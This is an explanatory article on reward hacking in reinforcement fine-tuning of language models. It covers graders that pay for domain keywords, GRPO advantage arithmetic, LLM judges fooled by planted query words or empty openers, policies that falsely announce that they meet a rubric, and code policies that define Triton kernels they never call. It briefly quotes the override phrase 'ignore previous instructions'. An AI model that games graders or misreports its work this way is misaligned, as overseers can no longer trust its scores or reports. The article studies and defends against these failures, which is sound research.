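# Reward hacking through domain vocabulary: when graded rewards pay for topical mentions instead of finished tasks

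## How graded rewards work and how a mention can earn one

Reward hacking means raising the score that a training process optimises without achieving, or while harming, what its designers meant the score to measure. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Designers often score a language model's answers in steps, with a little credit for staying on topic or naming the expected items, more for having the right form, and full credit only for doing the task. This allows one kind of reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect the lower credit by writing fluently in the terms of a field, such as medicine, contract law or weather data, without doing the task.

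### Sample, grade, update

Reinforcement fine-tuning takes a language model that already follows instructions and trains it further on a particular kind of task. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a service that the company is now winding down, describes a repeated cycle. For each prompt, the training program samples several answers from the model, and a *grader* gives each answer a numerical reward. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Practitioners call the model under training the *policy* because it is in effect a rule for choosing outputs. The grader can be a keyword rule, a program that runs tests, or a second language model, known as a *judge*. The policy learns only from the rewards and never needs to see a correct answer.

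The simplest reward is binary, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It is hard to dispute but close to useless for training a weak policy. OpenAI tells users of its service that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot bootstrap to a higher one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly explains that a model fresh from pretraining has no reward signal to learn from if it never samples a correct answer.

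A binary reward can often leave a model with nothing to learn from even when it solves some of the problems. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs that failed, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics with a binary reward and eight attempts per problem. On roughly 70% of the steps, every attempt failed and the update was exactly zero. Verma drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the average reward was 0.48 on the remaining steps, where some attempts passed and some failed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates how often this lack of signal would occur across a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems. Using one mid-sized model's recorded solve rates, it calculates that eight attempts at a problem would all pass or all fail, and so provide no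 training signal, 44% of the time.

Hence the *graded reward*, a score with several levels between failure and success. Each level, together with the condition that earns it, is a *tier*. Verma compares a binary reward to a cliff and a graded one to a ramp: two wrong answers can now be wrong by different amounts, so there is something to compare. OpenAI's *Graders*, a companion guide, gives the same advice in its design tips: "Produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp." (The next tip on the list is to guard against reward hacking.)

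For open-ended work, the grader often follows a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which an answer either meets or fails. Many are *presence criteria*, which an answer meets by containing something such as a fact, term or disclaimer. Under *additive scoring*, an answer gets points for each criterion or tier independently, and the program sums them. Under *conjunctive scoring*, an answer gets points for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them.

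Graders can easily reward an answer for using the right words. One of OpenAI's ready-made graders returns 1 if the output contains a given string. In the company's worked example, a model answers security questionnaires about a fictional firm. A judge scores the explanation on a five-level scale, and that score supplies half of the reward. One question asks whether the firm encrypts data in transit. The correct explanation is that the firm's policy document covers stored data but does not mention data in transit, so somebody needs to check. "All data is protected with encryption" earns 0.25. An answer asserting that the firm encrypts data both in transit and at rest earns 0.5, although it assumes what the document leaves open. Both answers mention encryption, but neither identifies the gap in the policy. The problem is easy to miss because the scores look reasonable as partial credit.

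### One task and three tiers

A small programming task makes the mechanism easier to follow. The prompt asks for a Python function that takes a list of daily temperatures and a threshold and returns the length of the longest run of days above the threshold. For the temperatures 18, 31, 33, 29, 32, 34, 35 and a threshold of 30, the function should return 3. The designer expects a weak policy to fail most of the time and so sets three tiers, with each answer earning the highest one it reaches:

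- 0.2 if domain terms appear ("temperature", "threshold", "streak");
- 0.5 if the code runs;
- 1.0 if the tests pass.

Suppose the policy writes a paragraph explaining that a threshold separates hot days from ordinary ones, that a streak ends when the temperature drops back, and that heat streaks matter for public health. The paragraph is accurate and earns 0.2. A real attempt at the function, with short variable names and one missing bracket, earns 0 because it contains none of the listed terms and does not run, even though a programmer could fix it in seconds.

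The second tier is no safer. Consider a file with this content:

```python
# Input: daily temperatures and a threshold
# Track the current streak of days above the threshold
# Return the longest streak
```

Python skips comments, so the file runs without an error, does nothing and stops. It earns 0.5.

The paragraph and the comment file are both *topical mentions*, meaning they consist of domain terms, named items or on-topic statements. *Task completion* is a separate property, which an output has when it does what the prompt asked, as shown by a test, a correct answer or an expert's check. A good answer will usually have both, since a working function may well contain a variable called `threshold`, and this overlap tempts designers to treat the words as a sign of progress. A grader's *false-positive rate* is the share of cases in which it accepts an output that should fail. If a grader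 tests for working code by checking only that the code runs, every comment-only file is a false positive. The designer could have discovered this before training by using a *negative control*, a deliberately worthless output given to the grader to see what score it gets.

### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what training optimises. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, for which

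J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B).

A proxy reward can rank one behavior above another when the true reward ranks them the other way around. Suppose, for example, that a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks a robot that cleans the attic above one that cleans both the bedroom and the kitchen.

The temperature tiers fit the definition, as a comparison of two hypothetical policies shows. Policy A always writes the comment-only file, so its average proxy reward is 0.5 and its true reward, which counts only passed tests, is 0. Policy B always makes a real attempt, which passes the tests 30% of the time and otherwise crashes but contains the domain terms. B's average proxy reward is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is lower than A's even though B solves 30% of its tasks and A solves none. Under these assumptions,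 real attempts earn a higher average proxy reward than comments only if they succeed more than 37.5% of the time.

The definition alone is very easy to satisfy. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant reward. Practically every useful grader is therefore hackable in this sense, so the important question is which policies the training is likely to reach.

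In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) give a later definition with more conditions. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. By this definition, the temperature tiers are not hackable if the tests are sound, because the policy that maximises the tiers passes every test. But a policy that has settled on comment-only files solves nothing, which is worse than where it started if it began with a 2% success rate. The definition doesn't cover this failure because it considers only the best possible policy, and with vocabulary rewards the damage happens before training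 reaches that policy. The looser sense given at the start, a rising score without the achievement behind it, is therefore more useful here.

### From scores to advantages

How strongly does training push towards the paragraph? That depends on the algorithm. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how well the policy ought to do on each prompt. GRPO gets its yardstick from the other answers to the same prompt, in four steps:

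1. Draw a group of answers to one prompt. Eight is a common number, though *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. Grade each answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. Make every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely and every token of one with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how far a single update can move the policy.

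The answers in a group share a prompt, so, as Verma points out, comparing them cancels out how hard the prompt was. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether an answer is good in absolute terms, only on whether it scores better than the others in its group.

Take a group of eight in which one answer is the paragraph about heat streaks, at 0.2, and the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.025. The population standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is about 0.066. The paragraph's advantage is (0.2 − 0.025) / 0.066 = +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives +2.47 and −0.35, which changes nothing of substance.)

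A designer who sees this coming might cut the mention tier to 0.02, reasoning that nobody would chase a fiftieth of the full reward. It makes no difference to this group. If the tier pays *t*, the mean is *t*/8 and the standard deviation is *t*√7/8, so the advantage of the mention is

(7*t*/8) / (*t*√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65,

and *t* has dropped out. At 0.02, at 0.2 or at 1.0, the answer is the same. The paragraph gets exactly the push that a fully correct function would get as the only success in its group. This is a side effect of a deliberate feature: *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages independent of scale, so that prompts with different reward ranges can sit in one training run.

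A correct answer in the group raises the mean, which lowers the mention's advantage. With one answer at 1.0, three at 0.2 and four at 0, the mean is 0.2, so the mention's advantage is 0. Other mixtures give the following results.

| Rewards in the group of eight | Mean | Advantage at 1.0 | Advantage at 0.2 | Advantage at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one 0.2, seven 0 | 0.025 | none in group | +2.65 | −0.38 |
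| one 1.0, one 0.2, six 0 | 0.15 | +2.59 | +0.15 | −0.46 |
| one 1.0, three 0.2, four 0 | 0.2 | +2.53 | 0 | −0.63 |
| one 1.0, seven 0.2 | 0.3 | +2.65 | −0.38 | none in group |

A single success in a group removes nearly all of a mention's advantage, and two successes always put the mention's reward below the group mean. Reducing the tier's reward to 0.02 would lower the advantage of the mentions in the third row from 0 to −0.34, almost as low as that of the failures. A smaller tier therefore helps only in groups that already contain a success.

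For a weak policy, most groups contain no successful answer. If each answer has a 2% chance of passing the tests, the chance that all eight in a group fail is 0.98 to the eighth power, or about 85%. With a binary reward, those groups would produce no update. With the tiers, they produce full-strength updates whose direction depends on whatever made some failed answers score higher than others, such as including the word "threshold". Larger groups would help but require much more compute, and even at 64 answers per prompt, about 27% of groups would still contain no success.

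The same process repeats at the next tier. Once the policy always writes on-topic paragraphs, all eight answers in a group earn 0.2, the standard deviation is zero, and the group provides no learning signal. If one answer then puts its remarks in code comments, it earns 0.5 against seven paragraphs at 0.2 and receives an advantage of +2.65. A working function would receive the same +2.65 against seven comment-only files, so the policy can still learn to finish the task, but only if it still writes functions. Probabilities sum to one, so as paragraphs and comments become more likely, other outputs become less likely. If real attempts become ten times rarer and the success rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the share of groups without a success rises from 85% to 98%.

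In some variants of GRPO, the size of a tier still affects the advantage. Liu and colleagues proposed one called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which uses the reward minus the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. They dropped the division for a different reason, which is that it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In the group with a single mention, the paragraph's advantage is +0.175 when the tier is worth 0.2 and +0.0175 when it is worth 0.02, so shrinking the tier does weaken the reinforcement for the mention.

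Removing the division can also keep the policy from learning a reward it was supposed to learn. *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards at once, reports an experiment in which a small model learned to call software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. With ordinary GRPO, the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from about 5% to 76%. Without the division, it ended at 0%, averaged over five runs, while accuracy was nearly the same. *GDPO* attributes this to unstable training.

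### The top score is still in the right place

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a familiar example of reward hacking in a boat racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and a trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players on average. Because the exploit scored higher than the intended behaviour, a perfect optimiser would have chosen it.

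The temperature tiers contain no such error. A function that passes the tests earns 1.0, the comments 0.5 and the paragraph 0.2. Checking the order of these scores would not reveal the problem, which is that the policy can write about streaks on almost any attempt but writes a correct function on only one in fifty. GRPO can reinforce only outputs that appear in the sample. Verma, writing about format rewards, observes that the policy optimizes whatever part of the reward it can reach, and warns that a reward for hitting certain keywords can rise with no gain in correct answers.

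Researchers agree less about where the fault lies. The most direct explanation is that the grader is too weak and accepts text or code that a more careful check would reject. Others blame the criteria, which may reward the wrong thing even when the grader applies them accurately. In *Better Call Reward*, for example, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal terms and length, and it mostly stopped giving answers. Another explanation is that adding up points lets an answer collect credit for easy items while missing the one that matters. Some researchers look at training conditions, such as how capable the policy is at the start and how hard its tasks are, to explain why a policy exploits a flawed reward in one run but not in another.

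## The view that the grader is too weak: cases from text generation

An answer to a physics question can sometimes earn the points for a derivation just by saying that it contains one. On one view, the fault lies with the grader. The criterion, "The answer derives the formula", is sound, since a physicist applying it would give no points for the claim alone. The solution under this view is a grader that gives the points only if the answer includes the derivation.

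*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the idea as an equation. The score that a judge J gives to an answer y is

J(y) = r_true(y) + B(y) + ε,

where r_true is the reward the answer deserves, ε is noise, and B is the judge's bias towards features such as length, flattery or an answer's praise of itself. Reward hacking occurs when training pushes up B instead of r_true. This suggests a test of the view: keep the answers and the criteria fixed, bring in a stricter grader, and the undeserved part of the score should disappear while the rest stays. (A stricter grader would not help where the rubric itself leaves something out, a separate failure that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also documents.)

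### Marking by keyword

The crudest graders of this kind match keywords. In 2020, the online teaching platform Edgenuity used one to mark American schoolwork, and it gave a boy 50 out of 100 within seconds for his first short-answer history homework. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* recounts that his mother, the historian Dana Simmons, worked out by trial and error how to beat the software. He then wrote two full sentences followed by a "word salad of all possibly applicable keywords", and got 100% on every assignment.

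Edgenuity stated on its website that, where an activity used keywords, an answer with none of them earned 0% and an answer with at least one earned 100%. That rule cannot give a single answer 50%, so the boy's first mark was presumably an average or came from some other rule. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reports that copying the question into the answer box also earned full marks, and that more than 20,000 US schools were on the platform. Teachers could review the marks, but students doubted that they did.

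A teacher with the same questions and expected answers would have failed the word salad, so this case fits the view well. Marking software built on language models also does better. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that padding written responses with meaningless text did not raise their scores. Duplicating a response lowered its score, and extra text helped only if it added meaningful new information. However, the researchers chose this padding in advance, whereas a policy in training keeps trying new outputs until something raises its reward.

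### Learned metrics and the word "conduct"

Before large language models became common as judges, researchers often trained a smaller model on human ratings and used its scores as the reward. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) showed that even a small flaw in such a model can ruin a training run.

One of their experiments treats Sudoku as text. A generator completes a grid from its first part, and its reward is a classifier's estimate of how likely the grid is to be valid. The researchers trained the classifier on a million labelled grids, including 500 invalid grids that they deliberately labelled "valid". Only those 500 ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of its test set, but it also accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. Soon after reinforcement learning began, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7. The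 average reward rose above 0.8, while the share of valid grids never reached 15%. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the planted errors, had a success rate of 74.7%.

In another version, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, and 659 of 1,000 that ended in something else. Its accuracy on its own test set was 96.5%. Accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data is a poor guide to how well a classifier will judge a policy's outputs once the policy has moved away from that source.

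In the translation experiments, Pang and colleagues used Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors, without planting any flaws in the data. They trained a scorer on these marks to predict whether each token was free of error. Experts had found no fault with 98.3% of the ellipses, so the scorer gave "..." a reward close to 1 wherever it appeared. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the translations contained one. In another run, the generator overused "conduct", a rare word that the experts had nearly always accepted. A sentence about countries reporting transmission of the Zika virus began "the 66 countries and regions have been able to conduct the evidence". In a third run, the generator overused "in accordance with".

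The researchers suspected that if they banned one token, the generator would find another, perhaps one that was harder to spot. The remedies they discuss include penalising the generator for drifting from its starting point, and continuing to collect human ratings of its latest outputs and retrain the metric on them. Their translation runs already used the drift penalty and still produced the ellipses. Retraining the metric addresses the grader's errors directly, but it takes a great deal of expert time. Their generators were small, specialised models, and they set out to show that such failures happen, without estimating how often.

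### Query words in worthless passages

Large language models read much better than those metrics, so they might be expected to see through planted words. Researchers who study search engines have tested this, because they increasingly use language models to label which passages answer which queries. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models from four companies with three different prompts. The models used a standard scale:

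- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query;
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query;
- 2: it has some answer, but an unclear or partly hidden one;
- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

The experiment was in effect a large set of negative controls. Some passages were 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English. Others were real passages that both a human assessor and the model under test had already labelled non-relevant. Alaofi and colleagues then inserted either the whole query at a random position or each of its words separately, but the correct label was still 0.

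With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of the random-word passages 3, or perfectly relevant. It mislabeled real passages more often but less severely, and most of those wrong labels were 1s. A 1 is arguably a fair reading of the scale, since a passage containing the query does seem related. The label amounts to a tier for topical mentions, so a reward based on this scale would reward them by design. Rating a string of random words 3, however, is plainly the grader's error. GPT-4o, the newest model tested, was highly resilient, particularly to random words.

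The usual quality check, agreement with human assessors, would not have caught the problem. GPT-4 agreed with human assessors about as well as they agree with one another, and the simple prompt looked good on that measure even though it was much easier to fool. With that prompt, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time when it called a passage non-relevant, but only 56% of the time when it called one relevant. In a training reward, false positives are the worse error because they reward the policy for output that should have failed.

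Whether newer models still fail depends on the model. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, put queries and keywords, repeated up to three times, at the start of random passages and passages of scrambled words. A later version of GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 to at most 1% of them, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B to at most 2.9%. Both models accepted relevant passages containing junk far more often. GPT-4o still gave a 2 or 3 to 97.9% of relevant passages with a random sentence added.

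Some small models remain easy to fool. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by adding one sentence to the start of non-relevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence could be the query itself, a remark that "goldfish" and "grow" are an example of word grouping, or a correct answer that avoided both words by saying that "orange cyprinids" "increase in size". With the whole query added, Gemma-3-4B rated most of the passages perfectly relevant (a score of 3), while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were fairly robust. The correct answer in unfamiliar words rarely got a 3 from any of the models. As in the temperature example, the grader gives too much credit for the expected words, but here it also gives too little for substance without them.

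Larger open models also respond to planted queries, though less strongly. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, found that inserting the query in English raised the false-positive rate from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. They also tried using a language model to filter out injected text before judging. The filter caught planted commands such as "ignore previous instructions" but generally did not treat query phrases as an attack. A modified filter removed nearly all exact copies of the query but missed some rephrased ones. The most effective attack on the filtered judges was fluent text that resembled a natural passage but did not answer the query. With that text, Qwen3-32B's false-positive rate reached 35% in English.

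### Openers accepted as solutions

People wrote the misleading text in those experiments, but in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a policy produced its own. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given a question, the correct reference answer and the policy's response, and had to check whether the final answers matched. Few criteria are clearer. Yet during one run the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openers such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge kept accepting.

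These phrases are common to problem-solving in any field, but they earned credit in the same way as the paragraph about heat streaks. To see how common the fault was, the researchers gave ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. None of the strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. Even Claude 4 Sonnet, which did well on most of the tests, accepted a blank space as correct for 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

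| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with human judges (Cohen's kappa; 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-32B (retrained) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Measuring agreement with human judges again did not reveal the weakness. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with them almost as well as GPT-4o did on ordinary responses, but it accepted two thirds of the empty responses.

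The last two rows show the repaired judges. Zhao and colleagues sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, typically one like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled these sentences wrong, added them to the original data and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the combined set. None of the ten test strings was in the new data, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. Their agreement with human judges shows that they did not become too strict.

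Simpler fixes were less reliable. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts raised Qwen2.5-7B's false-positive rate on grade-school arithmetic from 12.8% to 87.6%. Hiding the question, so that the judge compared only the response and the reference answer, cut the larger Qwen model's rate on the same problems from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-ended questions, the same change reduced that model's rate from 62.3% to 50.1%.

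This is the best evidence so far that a designer can train a grader to stop accepting empty words. But the false-positive rates for the repaired judges come from a fixed list of short strings, which is a much easier test than a policy that keeps searching for strings the judge will accept. Zhao and colleagues recommend that later work look at cues near the end of an answer, such as self-verification phrases.

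### Answers that announce their own content

A policy trained on science questions later learned to use phrases like these. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning with rubrics. In both, a larger teacher model could see the rubric but the student could not.

The first way was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The teacher received each question with its rubric and the weight of every criterion, and instructions to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. The student then learned to reproduce the teacher's finished answers. The second way, which Wang and colleagues propose, was on-policy distillation (OPD). The student wrote its own answer and, at every token, learned to match the probabilities that the teacher would assign to the next one.

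Both cases then used reinforcement learning, with a form of GRPO and eight answers per prompt. The judge was Qwen3-32B, the model whose false-positive rate rose from 26% to 38% in the relevance tests. It returned true or false for each criterion, with no explanation.

One prompt asked for a Boltzmann distribution and its partition function under a constraint that keeps particles a minimum distance apart. The distribution gives the probability of each arrangement of the particles, and the partition function is the sum that makes those probabilities add up to one. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the SFT-trained policy claimed that the combinatorial count "is first presented, followed by the partition function Z", that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that each section was clearly labelled. It ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it 1.000,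 though an answer of that length would probably have exceeded the 8,192 tokens the judge could read. The OPD-trained policy wrote out the partition function as a sum, stated which arrangements the constraint allows, and gave the formula for the distribution, but scored 0.648. If one policy had produced both answers in the same group, GRPO would have favoured the first.

Wang and colleagues searched for such announcements with a list of keywords and phrases. At step 600, the search flagged 75.2% of the SFT-trained policy's answers and 1.7% of the OPD-trained policy's. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers. They instructed it to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404 for the SFT-trained policy and from 0.894 to 0.889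 for the OPD-trained policy.

This is close to a direct test of the view, since the score fell by half when only the grading instructions changed and the answers, criteria and judge model stayed the same. Among the flagged answers alone, the average drop was about 0.57 points. The original grading had also stopped providing much signal for improving the policy. In 41.2% of the groups, all eight answers got full marks, so the rubric could not be used to distinguish answers that gave a derivation from those that only announced one.

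Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's high-scoring answers may have mixed claims of compliance with real content. The student would have learned both, and reinforcement learning would then have favoured the claims because the judge accepted them as evidence. When they removed the instruction to maximise the score in a second run, a different shortcut appeared. Asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, the policy wrote only an outline of an answer. One line read "Provide a quantitative example of 100,000 writes", but the answer contained no such example. The judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a simple check for at least five bullet points opening with words like "Discuss" or "Provide" flagged 42.6% of the policy's answers. Regrading lowered the policy's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

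### Grading that must quote its evidence

For their final comparison, Wang and colleagues gave a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, a longer prompt that names five kinds of shortcut:

- addressing the evaluator, for instance by mentioning the rubric, the grader or the score;
- unsupported self-certification, in which the answer asserts that it is complete, correct or long enough;
- an unexecuted answer plan, which lists what ought to be derived or discussed and never supplies it;
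- copying the criterion or stuffing in its keywords, without the explanation or calculation that the criterion requires;
- repetition or padding.

For each criterion, the judge decides separately whether an ordinary grader would accept the answer and whether the answer still meets the criterion when the shortcuts are ignored. When the support is in a particular place, the judge must quote one or two passages exactly, with their line numbers, and a script checks that the words appear on those lines. Criteria about the whole response need no quotation.

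The script can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the answer, but not that it does what the task requires. "Provide a quantitative example of 100,000 writes" is a genuine quotation from the solid-state drive answer, and only a reader who understands it will notice that it contains no example. For the earlier regrading, Wang and colleagues therefore also withdrew credit when the quotation was only a heading or a request for an answer. The judge's new verdicts lowered the SFT-trained policy's average from 0.830 to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it only slightly further, to 0.404. Requiring a quotation may still have made the judge read more carefully, but the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of the instruction to ignore claims.

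Quoting also does not test whether the content is true. Under its prompt, GPT-4o-mini should not treat ordinary mistakes or hallucinations as shortcuts, so a wrong formula can count as evidence that the answer gives a formula.

The regrading figures depend on imperfect flagging. Phrase matching misses announcements in unexpected wording and can catch innocent ones, and the rule for outlines also flags legitimate step-by-step advice. The stricter instructions applied to only 1.7% of the OPD-trained policy's answers, and the rest kept their original scores, so its small drop to 0.889 is less reassuring than it looks. The two methods were much closer in the final comparison, where GPT-4o-mini graded every answer. On held-out science questions, the 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.815 with SFT and 0.829 with OPD, and the 3-billion-parameter models scored 0.682 and 0.735. The judges and the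 answers differed from those in the regrading, and GPT-4o-mini could withdraw credit only when it was highly confident that a response was a clear case of gaming. Even so, it would be rash to treat 0.404 as the true quality of the SFT-trained policy's answers.

All of this regrading took place after training, so it cannot show how a policy would behave with the stricter grader as its reward. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) provides some evidence on that from policies trained with different graders. One policy trained on scores from the reward model Rubric-ARM-8B. On a test of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as word limits, 56 of its answers explicitly claimed to have complied, compared with one from the model before training. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. The paper's own judge, ReVeR, can run a program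 to count the words, so claims in the answer don't affect the count. Policies trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims. But a policy trained with another reward model, Rubric-RM-8B, made only one, so the word-counting program may not explain why the ReVeR policies made so few.

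## The view that the grader is too weak: cases from code generation

Models being trained to write *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), have repeatedly earned full reward with kernels that did nothing. This happened even though a grader can run code and check the result, which should make empty vocabulary easier to catch than in an essay. PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks, comes with fast kernels for common operations. Programmers who need something faster write their own in CUDA, Nvidia's low-level platform for GPU programming, or in Triton, a Python-based language that hides some of the hardware details.

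Most of the experiments use KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task is to rewrite a short PyTorch program with custom kernels so that it returns the same outputs, preferably faster. The 100 tasks in Level 1 each involve a single operation, such as a convolution, while the 100 in Level 2 each involve several operations in a row, which a good programmer would try to fuse into one kernel. The grader runs both programs on random inputs and compares the outputs.

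The tests are weak because PyTorch can already do everything the tasks ask for. A policy can pass them by calling the library, and comparing outputs will not reveal this because the outputs are correct. Requiring a custom kernel to do the computation is a sound criterion, but the tests don't check for it.

### Requiring a keyword

In *AutoTriton* (July 2025), Li, Wang and colleagues tried to close this gap by requiring a keyword. A Triton kernel starts with the line `@triton.jit`, which has Triton compile the function below it for the GPU. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. The reward was 1 for code that passed both the tests and a rule-based check that it was Triton, and 0 otherwise. Code without the keyword always got 0, but the keyword alone earned no reward, unlike the domain terms in the temperature example.

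The rule did make the model leave out the keyword less often. Before reinforcement learning, the model left it out on 4 of the 100 Level 1 tasks. Reinforcement learning with the tests alone raised that number to 25, and adding the rule brought it down to 6. On the 166 tasks of another benchmark, TritonBench-T, the counts were 4, 18 and 5.

But the policy could satisfy the rule without using a kernel. Li and colleagues found outputs that defined a kernel and never called it, as in this invented example:

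```python
@triton.jit
def relu_kernel(x_ptr, out_ptr, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    x = tl.load(x_ptr + i, mask=i < n)
    tl.store(out_ptr + i, tl.maximum(x, 0.0), mask=i < n)

def relu(x):
    return torch.relu(x)
```

The Triton kernel is reasonable, but the function `relu` never calls it and uses PyTorch instead. Deleting the first five lines would not change what the program does, but it would lower the reward from 1 to 0.

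In a milder version, the policy wrote a kernel for an easy step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the convolution to PyTorch. Li and colleagues describe such low-quality code as highly prevalent in all the models they evaluated, but they give no count. When they skipped supervised fine-tuning, the reward still climbed during training, but most of the outputs contained a kernel that the program never called.

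### Banning words

Also in July 2025, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, described the opposite approach, which was to give zero reward to code containing certain words. Their policy wrote CUDA kernels, and a correct program earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch. A copy of the PyTorch program would therefore earn about 1.3, while an honest kernel that ran at half of PyTorch's speed would earn only 0.8. Each ban was a response to something a policy had done:

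- `torch.nn` and `torch.nn.functional`, the parts of PyTorch that contain ready-made network operations, because the policy copied the original program;
- `try` and `except`, because it wrapped a faulty kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch;
- `pass`, Python's placeholder for an empty block, because it wrote an empty class that inherited everything from the original program.

These bans catch the unused kernel above if the code calls `torch.nn.functional.relu`, but a literal search for `torch.nn` would miss `torch.relu`, which does the same thing. Baronio and colleagues also introduced a broader ban on any PyTorch functional operator after the policy fused the simple operations in Level 2 tasks but left the convolutions in PyTorch.

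Bans can also reject legitimate solutions. A KernelBench solution normally builds on `torch.nn.Module`, and the prompt in *Kevin* allows `torch.nn` for parameters, containers and initialisation. One of the paper's best kernels, which ran 1.93 times as fast as PyTorch, uses it for all three. A literal ban on `torch.nn` would have given that kernel zero, so the check presumably made exceptions. The original program for that task also contains the comment "Forward pass of the model", and a plain text search for `pass` would reject a solution that kept the comment. Baronio and colleagues do not report how many outputs the bans rejected or how many of those contained a real kernel.

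### Six ways to avoid using a kernel

Both approaches look at the program's text, but what matters is how the program uses the kernel. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) list six types of hack they observed while training OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton. In all six, the custom kernel contributes nothing to the answer. The following table shows how the hacks differ in how closely their code resembles a real solution. The yes and no entries follow from the descriptions of the hacks.

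| Hack | What the code does | Defines a kernel? | Refers to it from the main program? | Runs it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the library operation directly | No | No | No |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it | Yes | No | No |
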